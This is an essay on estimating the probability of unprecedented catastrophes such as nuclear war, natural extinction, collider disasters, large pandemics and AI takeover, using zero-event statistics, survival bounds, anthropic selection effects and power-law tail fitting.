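# Estimating unprecedented catastrophes from partial analogues, and what this can tell us about AI risk

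## Estimating a catastrophe that has no record

Risk analysts usually estimate how likely a disaster is, and how much harm it would do, by counting earlier disasters of the same kind, using records such as river levels and storm insurance claims. There are no past cases to count for a nuclear winter (the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause), a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, or an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over human affairs that people cannot take back. To estimate these risks, analysts have to use data from related events that did happen, such as volcanic eruptions, ordinary epidemics, false alarms at missile-warning stations, or AI systems misbehaving in tests.

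An *analogue* is an observed event or system that supplies the data. The *target event* is the unobserved catastrophe whose probability or severity the analyst wants to estimate. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding when data about an analogue also hold for its target. But the target event's absence from the record also provides some information, and it makes sense to see what can be learned from it before using analogues.

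### The arithmetic of zero events

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since, as the Morning Star noted in *This Hiroshima Day, we are closer than ever to nuclear war* (2026). After 81 years without nuclear use in war, what is the probability of it next year?

The observed frequency of nuclear war is 0 in 81 years, but hardly anyone would accept zero as the annual probability. The cryptographer Martin Hellman compares each year to the toss of a coin of unknown bias, where tails is a year without nuclear war. Writing after 66 tails in a row, he argued that such a run makes the chance of heads hard to estimate. Statisticians have two standard ways to estimate it anyway.

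One is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has occurred S times in T trials, the rule puts its probability on the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2). Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, explain where this comes from. The analyst starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of the probability p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before any evidence comes in, then updates on the record and takes the average. The effect is to add one imaginary occurrence and one imaginary non-occurrence to the data. With no occurrences in n years the rule reduces to 1/(n + 2), so 81 quiet years give 1/83, or 1.2%. (The bombings of 1945 do not count as an occurrence here. An analyst who starts the clock at the first event has guaranteed that the record contains it, so it carries no information about the rate.)

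The other method finds an upper limit, the highest yearly probability at which 81 quiet years would not be surprising. If the probability is p every year, the chance of n quiet years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For n = 81, the limit is 3.7%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons with spotless records to remember this formula, which works well once n exceeds about 30.

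The 3/n figure is a ceiling, but people often mistake it for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) proposes 2/(5n) when the user needs a single best figure, which comes to 0.5% for the nuclear record. It also warns that multiplying several 3/n ceilings together gives a result far more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests. A ceiling is not always the cautious choice, either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the 3/n ceiling as the false-positive rate gave the child a 1.8% chance of having the disease. The paper's own, lower estimate of that rate gave 5.3%, so using the ceiling understated the danger by a factor of about three.

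Their larger complaint is about the prior. A uniform prior gives even odds that p exceeds one half, which in the nuclear case means assuming, before looking at any history, a 50% chance that nuclear war comes more often than every other year. The Jeffreys prior, also in common use, puts most of its weight near 0 and 1, and gives an estimate of 0.6% from the same 81 years instead of 1.2%. The choice of prior strongly affects the estimate because the record contains no events, whereas with many events it would hardly matter.

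The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil imagine a region that has gone a decade without an earthquake. An analyst who treats the decade as one trial gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade, while an analyst who treats it as ten yearly trials gets 10/21, nearly a half. To fix this, they work in continuous time and put the chance of at least one event in the next t years, after T years with none, at 1 − 1/(1 + t/T). For nuclear use next year that is 1/82, almost the same as before, because the discrepancy is small when the record is as long as 81 years. It is larger when the record is short. For AI takeover, an analyst could start the record in 1956, when the field got its name, or in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Laplace's rule then gives about 1/72 or 1/6 for the coming year, and the rule provides no basis for choosing between the two dates.

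### The constant-rate assumption

All these calculations assume that p was the same in 1946 and in 1962 and will be the same next year, and this assumption matters more than the choice of formula. Laplace's rule puts a prior on a single p that every trial shares. The 3/n limit comes from multiplying 1 − p by itself n times. The continuous version assumes that events arrive at random at a fixed average rate. Statisticians call this premise *stationarity*, meaning that the process producing the events does not change over time.

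If the yearly risk of nuclear use can change, a record of years without it is much weaker evidence about the risk today. Suppose the risk stood at 1% a year for 80 years and then jumped to 30%. The chance of getting through all 81 years would be 0.99⁸⁰ × 0.70, or about 31%, so a clean record would not be very surprising. It would also be unsurprising if the risk had peaked in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and fallen close to zero since. The record limits the total risk over the whole period, but not how that risk was divided between years. The Morning Star editorial argues that the world is now closer than ever to nuclear war. A believer in deterrence might argue the opposite, and counting years without nuclear use cannot settle the disagreement.

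### Base rates, return periods and two kinds of calibration

A *base rate* is the number of events of a given kind per year or per opportunity, and a *reference class* is the set of past cases used to calculate it. For nuclear use, the reference class could be the years since 1945 or the crises between nuclear powers. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) counts only a handful of crises since 1945 in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible. If a handful means five, Laplace's rule gives a 1/7 chance of nuclear use in the next such crisis, and the yearly chance depends on how often such crises occur. Choosing a reference class is even harder for AI.

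For events that come in many sizes, analysts use the *exceedance probability*, the yearly chance of an event of at least a given size. Its inverse is the *return period*. A "100-year flood" is one that a river has a 1% chance of equalling or exceeding in any year, as the US Geological Survey explains in *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. Such floods do not come at regular intervals, and a house on the 100-year floodplain has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰) of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Even here stationarity, the assumption that the odds stay constant over time, is doubtful, because paving, dams and climate change can all alter the size of flood that has a 1% chance each year.

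*Calibration* has two meanings in this field. Model calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until it reproduces observed events. *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils* (Mignan, 2022) gives a typical example, a formula that predicts an earthquake's magnitude from the length of the fault that ruptures. With its two constants fitted, the formula is magnitude = 5.08 + 1.16 × log₁₀(length in kilometres), which gives 7.4 for a 100-kilometre rupture. Forecast calibration means that events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, rain falls on about a tenth of the days to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain. Tuning a smoke model until it matches a wildfire plume therefore doesn't show that a stated 10% chance of nuclear winter is well calibrated.

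It is nearly impossible to check whether forecasts of unprecedented catastrophes are well calibrated. Kwong and colleagues make this point about nuclear use, where forecasters would need many detonations and near misses to learn from. They describe an exercise from March 2022 in which eight forecasters with excellent track records on other questions estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London over the following month. Their estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a factor of four million.

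### What analysts borrow

Borrowing data from an analogue can work well. Winkler and colleagues consider a new contrast agent, a substance injected before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the 3/n upper limit on the risk is 1.8%. But radiologists knew that the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. An analyst who centres the prior on that figure, and allows a 5% chance that the new agent is more than five times as risky, gets a best estimate of 0.022% and an upper limit of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the 3/n limit. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the analogue, so the estimate is only as reliable as the judgement that the two agents are alike.

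Here the borrowed quantity was a frequency. Analysts also borrow severities and knowledge of mechanisms, and each requires something different of the analogue. The models that insurers use for natural disasters already separate frequency from severity. In Mignan's account, each simulated event has a yearly rate and a loss, and the loss depends on how intense the event is at each place, what assets are there, and how easily they break. A modeller can therefore take the rate from one source and the damage from another. For nuclear winter, analysts might use false alarms to help estimate the rate of war, and a large eruption to help estimate the amount of cooling. A wildfire might show only that smoke can heat up in sunlight and rise into the stratosphere, which is evidence of a mechanism and gives no probability by itself. Treating such evidence as evidence of frequency causes a good deal of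 confusion.

### Four conditions for a transfer

Critics of particular estimates tend to raise the same few objections. The checklist below combines them, though none of the works cited here contains it in this form. Borrowed data apply to a target event when four *transfer conditions* hold.

1. The same mechanism is at work. Failure: the only wartime nuclear attacks struck a country that did not know the weapon existed, so the threat of it could not have forced a surrender beforehand, whereas such threats are central to a nuclear crisis today.
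2. The analyst knows how frequency or damage scales with size. Failure: a trend in terrorist attacks that holds across three orders of magnitude need not hold across the next seven.
3. Exposure and defences are similar. Failure: most past epidemics spread without air travel, megacities or factory farms, and also without modern laboratory safety rules.
4. The record is complete. Failure: a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to write it down, which is a *selection effect*.

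*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, uses records of terrorist attacks to estimate the chance that terrorism causes human extinction. Researchers had catalogued the deaths in more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but common enough to dominate the average. titotal extended this trend to an attack that kills everyone and got a probability of 3 in a billion over 50 years, but advised readers not to take the figure seriously. A slight downward bend in the trend would cut the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more, and the slope had changed a great deal during the 50 years. Thousands of data points did not make the estimate reliable, because no attack had killed anywhere near the whole population.

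titotal applies the same reasoning to AI. A count of deaths that AI has caused so far would probably yield a tiny probability of extinction, and it would describe present systems, while the worry concerns later ones. Such a count would breach the mechanism and scaling conditions, and probably the one about exposure and defences as well. It can be complete and still be useless for the purpose.

Records can also mislead because they are short. If asteroids of a given size hit the Earth with probability 0.004 a year, the chance of seeing no hit in a century is about two in three. This example comes from the most thorough survey of such estimates, a review from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

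### How researchers have put numbers on existential hazards

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collects 67 published probability claims about 13 kinds of hazard and sorts the methods behind them into four families. Analytical arguments start from general premises, such as humanity's likely position in its own history. Modelling approaches include extrapolation from past events, fault trees (diagrams of how smaller failures combine into a large one) and the adaptation of big scientific models. Subjective approaches rely on the opinion of one expert or the average of many. Structured approaches are meant to improve on raw opinion, and include prediction markets and the Delphi technique, in which experts revise anonymous estimates over several rounds.

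The reviewers rated each method for rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy. Extrapolation and simple "toy" models scored Low on everything except accessibility. The reviewers cite two teams that used the same toy model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza and got answers more than seven orders of magnitude apart. Adapting large scientific models scored High on everything except accessibility, where it scored Very Low. No method was best on every criterion. The reviewers were more troubled by how researchers used the methods. Researchers kept repeating figures from poor applications of a method when sounder estimates existed, and few stated their uncertainty even where doing so would have taken little effort.

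These ratings are informal, and a single mark for extrapolation covers both asteroid counts and bioterrorism death tolls, which meet the transfer conditions to very different degrees. These limits do less to weaken the finding on AI. Every source in the review that discussed the threat from AI relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument. Since 2020 developers and governments have begun testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour, so estimates can now draw on more evidence.

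How good an estimate has to be depends on its use. In an earlier working paper, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) distinguish predicting a catastrophe, which requires an accurate figure, from setting priorities, for which a ranking may be enough. They cite a 90% range of 0.001% to 7% a year for accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They rightly treat so wide a range as a reason to take the risk seriously rather than to put it off, because evidence that cannot rule out 7% a year is itself grounds for concern.

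The table lists the main kinds of borrowed evidence, with the transfer condition that gives most trouble in each case.

| Analogue | Target event | What analysts borrow | Condition most in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's long survival | Extinction from natural causes | Frequency, as an upper limit | Complete record |
| Death tolls of past epidemics | A pandemic larger than any on record | Frequency and severity | Known scaling |
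| Natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents | An engineered pandemic | Frequency and severity | Same mechanism |
| Volcanic eruptions and wildfires | Nuclear winter | Severity and mechanism | Known scaling |
| Near misses and minor accidents | Nuclear war, major AI accidents | Frequency | Complete record |
| Tests of AI systems | Catastrophic misuse of AI, AI takeover | Mechanism, sometimes frequency | Similar exposure and defences |
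| Conquests, extinctions and past technologies | AI takeover | Frequency and mechanism | Same mechanism |

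## Long survival as an upper limit on risk

The record of natural hazards is much longer than the 81 years without nuclear war. Asteroids, volcanic eruptions and infectious diseases have threatened humans for as long as humans have existed, and none has killed them all. Surviving so many years of exposure suggests that these hazards are unlikely to cause human extinction in any given year. This inference doesn't require a list of hazards, so it also covers natural hazards that nobody has thought of. Its target event is human extinction from natural causes, and its analogue is the human past.

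### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

The most detailed version comes from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. Fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so the most cautious calculation starts 200,000 years ago. As with the 3/n limit, the chance of surviving t years at a yearly risk p is (1 − p)ᵗ. With t = 200,000:

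- at p = 1/14,000, the chance of surviving is 0.0000006, or about 1 in 1.6 million;
- at p = 1/87,000, it is 0.10, or 1 in 10.

These results agree with those of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who calculated the yearly risks at which surviving this long would have a chance of one in a million and one in ten. They conclude that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 (the exact one-in-a-million value is nearer 1 in 14,500) and probably below 1 in 87,000. Over a century, those limits come to 0.7% and 0.1%. The ordinary 95% limit falls between them, at 1 in 67,000 a year.

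The word "probably" needs care because the calculation gives the chance of humans surviving this long if the yearly risk is 1 in 87,000, which differs from the chance that the risk is that high given that they survived. An analyst with independent reasons to expect a high risk could still believe in one after seeing this record, but those reasons would have to be very strong. At a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, for example, humans would have had about a 1-in-485-million chance of lasting this long.

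An earlier starting date gives a tighter limit:

| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives such a record a 1-in-10 chance | Yearly risk that gives it a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
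| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Each earlier start date requires assuming that people today face the same risk as more distant ancestors did. The last row has a further problem, because a genus can survive while species within it die out, as *Homo erectus* and *Homo habilis* did.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked the limits against past extinctions. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominins, the group made up of humans and their extinct close relatives, is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. That implies a yearly risk of roughly one in a million. Estimates for mammals vary widely, and the highest is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. All these rates are well below 1 in 87,000. They give much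 less support to the limit of 1 in 870,000 in the last row, because the highest mammal estimate and the uncorrected hominin rate both exceed it.

The frequency of individual hazards provides another check. An asteroid at least 5 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. Only very large volcanic eruptions are frequent enough to come near the limits, at one every 17,000 years by one estimate. But such eruptions need not endanger the species. The most severe of the past 2 million years was at Toba, in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago. Human communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time.

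### Selection effects and the anthropic shadow

If humans had died out, nobody would be here to measure how long they had survived. Survivors may therefore always look back on a long and fairly safe past, however dangerous their world is. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this selection effect makes people underestimate the risk of natural catastrophes. The shadow is the set of past disasters that would have left no observers.

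Ćirković and colleagues show how survivors' records understate risk, using a simple model that Ćirković (2007) had used earlier in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. Suppose a Toba-sized eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 100 planets like the Earth, 50 have no eruption, and humans survive on five of the 50 that do. Humans are therefore alive on 55 planets, and only five of those, or 9%, have a record of an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. In general, if P is the chance of the eruption and Q the chance of surviving it, survivors find an eruption with frequency PQ/(1 − P + PQ). As Q approaches zero, the true chance becomes an ever larger multiple of that frequency. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in past records as a guide to the risk of events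 that would certainly kill everyone.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled this worry by assuming that a species must take some further step after it appears, such as acquiring language or science, before it can study its own record. If that step has the same chance of happening every year, the limits change little. Even if the step would normally take billions of years, the limit of 1 in 14,000 loosens only to 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. When extinction tends to come quickly, the few species that reach the step are the ones that reached it quickly, and they have a short past, so a long past is still evidence of a low risk.

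This result fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop. Every scientist would then look back on a past of about that length, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a rigid timetable is implausible. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

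Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is necessary in the first place. The factor of 5.5 answers the question of what survivors will find if the chance of an eruption is 50%. Analysts face the reverse question, since they have the record and want the chance. A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose people have lived through 11 periods with one eruption, which they had a 10% chance of surviving, and the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11. Two things bear on the choice:

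- Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1/11.
- Among survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if the chance is 1/2. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.

Together they favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1. Getting one head in 11 coin tosses would give the same odds about the coin. The deadliness of the eruption doesn't affect these odds, because it reduces the probability of the record by the same factor under both hypotheses.

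Long survival can put an upper limit on risk only if it counts as evidence, even though nobody would be here to ask the question if humanity had died out. Thomas defends counting it by imagining a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. She could have seen humanity die out, so its survival is evidence for her about the risk, and a human who knows the same facts should draw the same conclusion. That seems right, but the question is not settled. *A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) accepts the anthropic shadow and argues that in most plausible cases it cuts the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100. It also draws the unusual conclusion that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue and that a surprisingly small human action could set it off.

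This affects the 200,000-year limits less than one might expect. If Thomas is right, they need no change, and if the constant-chance model is right, they are off by less than a factor of two.

### Pandemics and other hazards that have changed

The survival record is a poorer guide for hazards that modern life has changed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues restrict their limits to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. David Manheim, who studies pandemic risk, objected in 2018 to using the historical record to dismiss natural pandemics. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, reports Manheim's main points and extends them to other hazards.

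For most of prehistory, people lived in scattered groups. A pathogen that killed everyone it reached might have wiped out one isolated population, gone no further, and left nothing for archaeologists to find. The same pathogen could now travel by air between crowded cities. Today's larger population also has more contact with wild animals, and factory farms give diseases another way to cross into people. Long survival is therefore compatible with a high risk of extinction from a natural pandemic today. Two of the transfer conditions are doubtful here, because exposure has changed and the record may lack the outbreaks that would have served as a warning. Medicine and public health have also improved, but we can't tell from the survival record whether these improvements outweigh the added exposure.

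Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern travel could make a natural disease more dangerous, but argue that the limit still constrains pessimistic estimates. Anyone who puts the yearly risk of extinction from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must also believe that modern conditions have raised it at least 14-fold, or 870-fold on the tightest limit. The same test can be applied to an extrapolation from Duke-NUS, a medical school in Singapore. *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* estimates that a pandemic capable of killing everyone is likely within 12,000 years. If that means a constant risk of 1 in 12,000 a year, humans had only about a 1-in-17-million chance of surviving this long, so either the danger is mostly modern or the extrapolation is wrong.

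Catastrophes short of extinction also matter. Baum points out that civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and could be badly damaged by events that earlier humans would hardly have noticed. The solar storm of 1859 disrupted telegraph systems. Published estimates put storms of that size at one every 100 to 500 years, so they must have occurred hundreds of times in the human past, but they did almost no harm until people built electrical networks. We can therefore learn very little from 200,000 years of survival, mostly by foragers, about whether a power grid would survive the next such storm.

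### Cosmic rays and particle colliders

Physicists have made a similar argument about a danger that people would create themselves. Colliders drive beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics of two of them, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, feared three disasters. A collision might make a black hole that swallows the Earth, or a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. It might also tip empty space into a lower energy state, a process called vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The standard reply is that the Earth, the Moon and the stars have survived even though cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have always struck them, many with more energy than any collider can reach.

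Cosmic rays and colliders produce collisions by the same mechanism, or nearly the same. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the main difference. A cosmic ray hits matter at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving at great speed and is less likely to interact with anything, while two beams that meet head-on could create something slow enough to stay. In 1999, Dar, De Rújula and colleagues addressed this difference for strangelets by considering collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Magnetic fields would slow the resulting strangelets, and newly forming stars would absorb them. From the observed rate of supernovae, the team calculated an upper limit on the risk of 2 in a billion for each year of running the RHIC. For black holes, Giddings and Mangano (2008) studied white dwarfs and neutron stars. If cosmic rays produced black holes that could consume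 the Earth quickly, those dense stars would not last nearly as long as astronomers observe.

The remaining problem was a selection effect. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) objected that people could only find themselves on a planet that still existed, so the Earth's survival alone proves little. The survival of other planets and old stars avoids most of this problem, because people would still be here to notice if one of them had been destroyed. It does not help with vacuum decay, because nobody could see the bubble coming before it arrived.

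So Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead. If vacuum decay were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before the decay reached their region. The Earth formed relatively late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be very unlikely if such catastrophes struck a typical region more than about once in a billion years. Natural collisions of the relevant kind outnumber those in colliders by at least a thousand to one, which puts the yearly risk from a collider below one in a trillion. Thomas considers this correction unnecessary too, and taking the age of the universe at face value gives a somewhat lower risk.

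### When the argument itself may be flawed

With a figure as small as one in a trillion, the chance that somebody made a mistake in deriving it matters more than the figure. Ord and colleagues observe that a safety report can only give the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

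where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose a report arrives at one in a billion. Allow a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report had said 10%, the same allowance would hardly have changed the answer.

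One way to check whether 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable allowance for error is to look at retractions. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. They sort errors into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. Calculation errors are a concern for the strangelet analysis, which needed about 30 steps. If each step has even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the analysis has a 0.3% chance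 of containing one, which is over a million times the risk it estimates.

The survival paper, which Ord also co-wrote, contains two small slips of this last kind. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe eruptions every 17,000 years as more frequent than their 1-in-14,000 limit, when they are slightly less frequent. They also give a survival chance as 1 in 200 million when it works out at 1 in 485 million. Neither slip affects the limits. But the paper's one-in-a-million threshold is not the chance that the conclusion is wrong, because the assumption of a constant risk is much more likely than that to fail.

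The hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A), and the worked example assumes a value for it. An argument for safety can be flawed even when the thing is safe. The RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found and repaired the gap in its safety case, and the conclusion still held. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a level of risk that might be acceptable. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, and the safety case has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument. A sceptic could answer that a speculative disaster with no positive evidence behind it deserves a far lower figure by default, which may well be true, but this is a judgement about unknown physics of the kind that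 the cosmic-ray argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

Adding a second, independent argument helps more than refining the first. If two such arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano built their case this way. They argue that black holes made in a collider should evaporate at once. If they do not, they should keep their electric charge. The Earth would then also have stopped the black holes that cosmic rays make, and it has not been harmed. The safety case rests on the long lives of dense stars only if both claims are wrong.

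### Four years without an AI takeover

The same arithmetic gives only a very weak upper limit on the risk of an AI takeover. Chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, so by late 2026 there had been four years without a takeover. Setting (1 − p)⁴ equal to 5% gives a limit of 53% a year. (The 3/n shortcut gives 75%, because it does not work for so few trials.) Even a takeover risk of one in three each year would leave about a 20% chance of four years without one, so the record does not rule out a risk that high.

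Counting conversations instead of years makes the sample look much larger but doesn't improve the limit. After N conversations and no takeover, the 95% limit is 3/N for each conversation. The limit for the coming year is 53% again if it has a quarter as many conversations as the past four years combined, and 95% if use has grown so fast that it has as many as all four.

A more serious problem is that inferring a limit from past survival assumes the risk stays constant. Asteroids today are much like those of 200,000 years ago, but developers keep replacing AI systems with more capable ones. If a takeover requires abilities that no system has had so far, the risk over the past four years was zero, whatever it may be later, and forty such years would have been no more informative than four. AI also has no counterpart to cosmic rays, which have been causing collisions like those in particle accelerators,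 at higher energies, for billions of years. The limit that Tegmark and Bostrom derived covers annihilation by a hostile race of space-colonising robots, which is on their list of cosmic hazards, but not disasters that become possible only once people have developed the technology.

The survival record provides a baseline for comparison with AI. If all natural hazards together carry an extinction risk below 1 in 14,000 a year, then a 1% risk of extinction from AI over the next century, or about 1 in 10,000 a year, would exceed their combined risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make this kind of comparison for nuclear war. They take President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was between one in three and even, and suppose that 0.1% of nuclear wars would end in extinction. This gives a risk for 1962 more than four times their most cautious limit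 on natural risk. In both comparisons, the figure for the human-made risk is somebody's judgement, which the survival record cannot replace.

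## Extrapolating from past epidemics to larger ones

The survival record puts an upper limit on estimates of the risk of human extinction, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the risk of a pandemic that kills a hundred million people, or a billion. To estimate that risk, analysts fit a curve to the death tolls of the larger past epidemics and extend it beyond the largest. Past epidemics are the same kind of event as these pandemics, only smaller, so there is less doubt about the mechanism than with most analogues. It is more doubtful that the curve holds at larger scales, because the part that matters most lies beyond all the data.

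### Fitting the tail

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for 39% of the deaths. Like the terrorist attacks titotal discussed, epidemics have a heavy tail, so a few very large events largely determine the average.

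The *tail exponent*, written α, measures how fast the chance of an event falls as its size grows. For large x, the chance that an event exceeds size x is proportional to 1/x^α, a relationship called a power law. Doubling x halves this chance if α is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if α is 2. A lower exponent therefore means more very large events.

Going from a list of death tolls to a yearly probability takes four steps.

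1. Choose a threshold, u, where the tail begins. Cirillo and Taleb chose 200,000 deaths, which 25 of the 72 epidemics reached.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which those epidemics exceed the threshold. It puts the chance that an epidemic larger than u is also larger than x at [1 + ξ(x − u)/β]^(−1/ξ). The scale β reflects the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how slowly the chance falls. For large x the formula becomes a power law with exponent 1/ξ. Cirillo and Taleb got β = 1.17 million and ξ = 1.62, so their tail exponent is 0.62.
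3. Multiply by the event rate, the number of epidemics per year that pass the threshold.
4. Read off the exceedance probability for the size of interest, and invert it to get the return period.

The formula in step 2 gives a 4.8% chance that an epidemic above the threshold kills at least 100 million people. One of the 25 epidemics (4%), the Black Death, was that large, so the curve matches the data there. Cirillo and Taleb stop at this point, but their table contains the data for the last two steps. Over the whole record, an epidemic passed the threshold about once every 98 years, which gives a return period of about 2,100 years for 100 million deaths. Since 1900, six have passed it (COVID-19 had not yet done so when they compiled the table), or one every 20 years, which gives a return period of about 420 years. The same curve therefore produces two answers that differ by a factor of five.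 Part of the gap may be real, since a larger population allows larger tolls, but much of it must come from ancient epidemics that nobody recorded.

The mathematical reason for using this family of curves is that, for a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the smaller events look like. It is difficult to decide how high is high enough. *How far can you go?*, a review of extrapolation methods in enzyme research, puts the usual threshold around the 90th to 95th percentile of the data. For 72 epidemics, the 90th percentile would leave about seven to fit. Cirillo and Taleb's threshold is near the 65th, which gives them more data but a weaker guarantee that the formula applies.

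### The exponent and the population ceiling

Small differences in the exponent α have very large effects far from the data. Suppose an epidemic kills at least one million people, and death tolls above that level follow a power law. The chance that it kills at least eight billion, roughly everyone, is then (8 billion ÷ 1 million)^(−α), or 8,000^(−α).

| Tail exponent | Chance of eight billion deaths | Average toll, with totals capped at eight billion |
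|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 89 | 178 million |
| 1 | 1 in 8,000 | 10 million |
| 1.5 | 1 in 716,000 | 3 million |

The last column needs the cap because a power law with an exponent of 1 or less has no finite average. With an exponent of 0.5, epidemics ten times as large are about a third as likely, so each tenfold range of sizes adds about three times as many expected deaths as the range below it. The total keeps growing until epidemic size reaches the number of people alive. If the world population were twice as large, the average in the first row would rise by 41% and the average in the last row by a fraction of a percent. When the exponent is low, the expected toll is infinite without a cap, and any finite estimate depends heavily on where the cap is set.

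Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by transforming the data before fitting. If L is the smallest toll of interest and H is the world population, 7.7 billion at the time, they replace each toll x by

z = L − H × ln[(H − x)/(H − L)].

As x approaches H, z goes to infinity, so z can be modeled with an unbounded curve. They fit the generalized Pareto distribution to z and convert the result back into deaths, which gives a finite average toll. They report an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million for the 25 observed tolls, and conclude that the simple historical average understates the risk.

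The published average of 20.1 million appears to be an error, and the understatement is larger than they thought. Their fitted values imply an average of about 57 million. The published figure uses the scale parameter for all 72 epidemics instead of the one for the 25 largest. Correcting this raises the average over all 72 from the reported 7 million to about 20 million.

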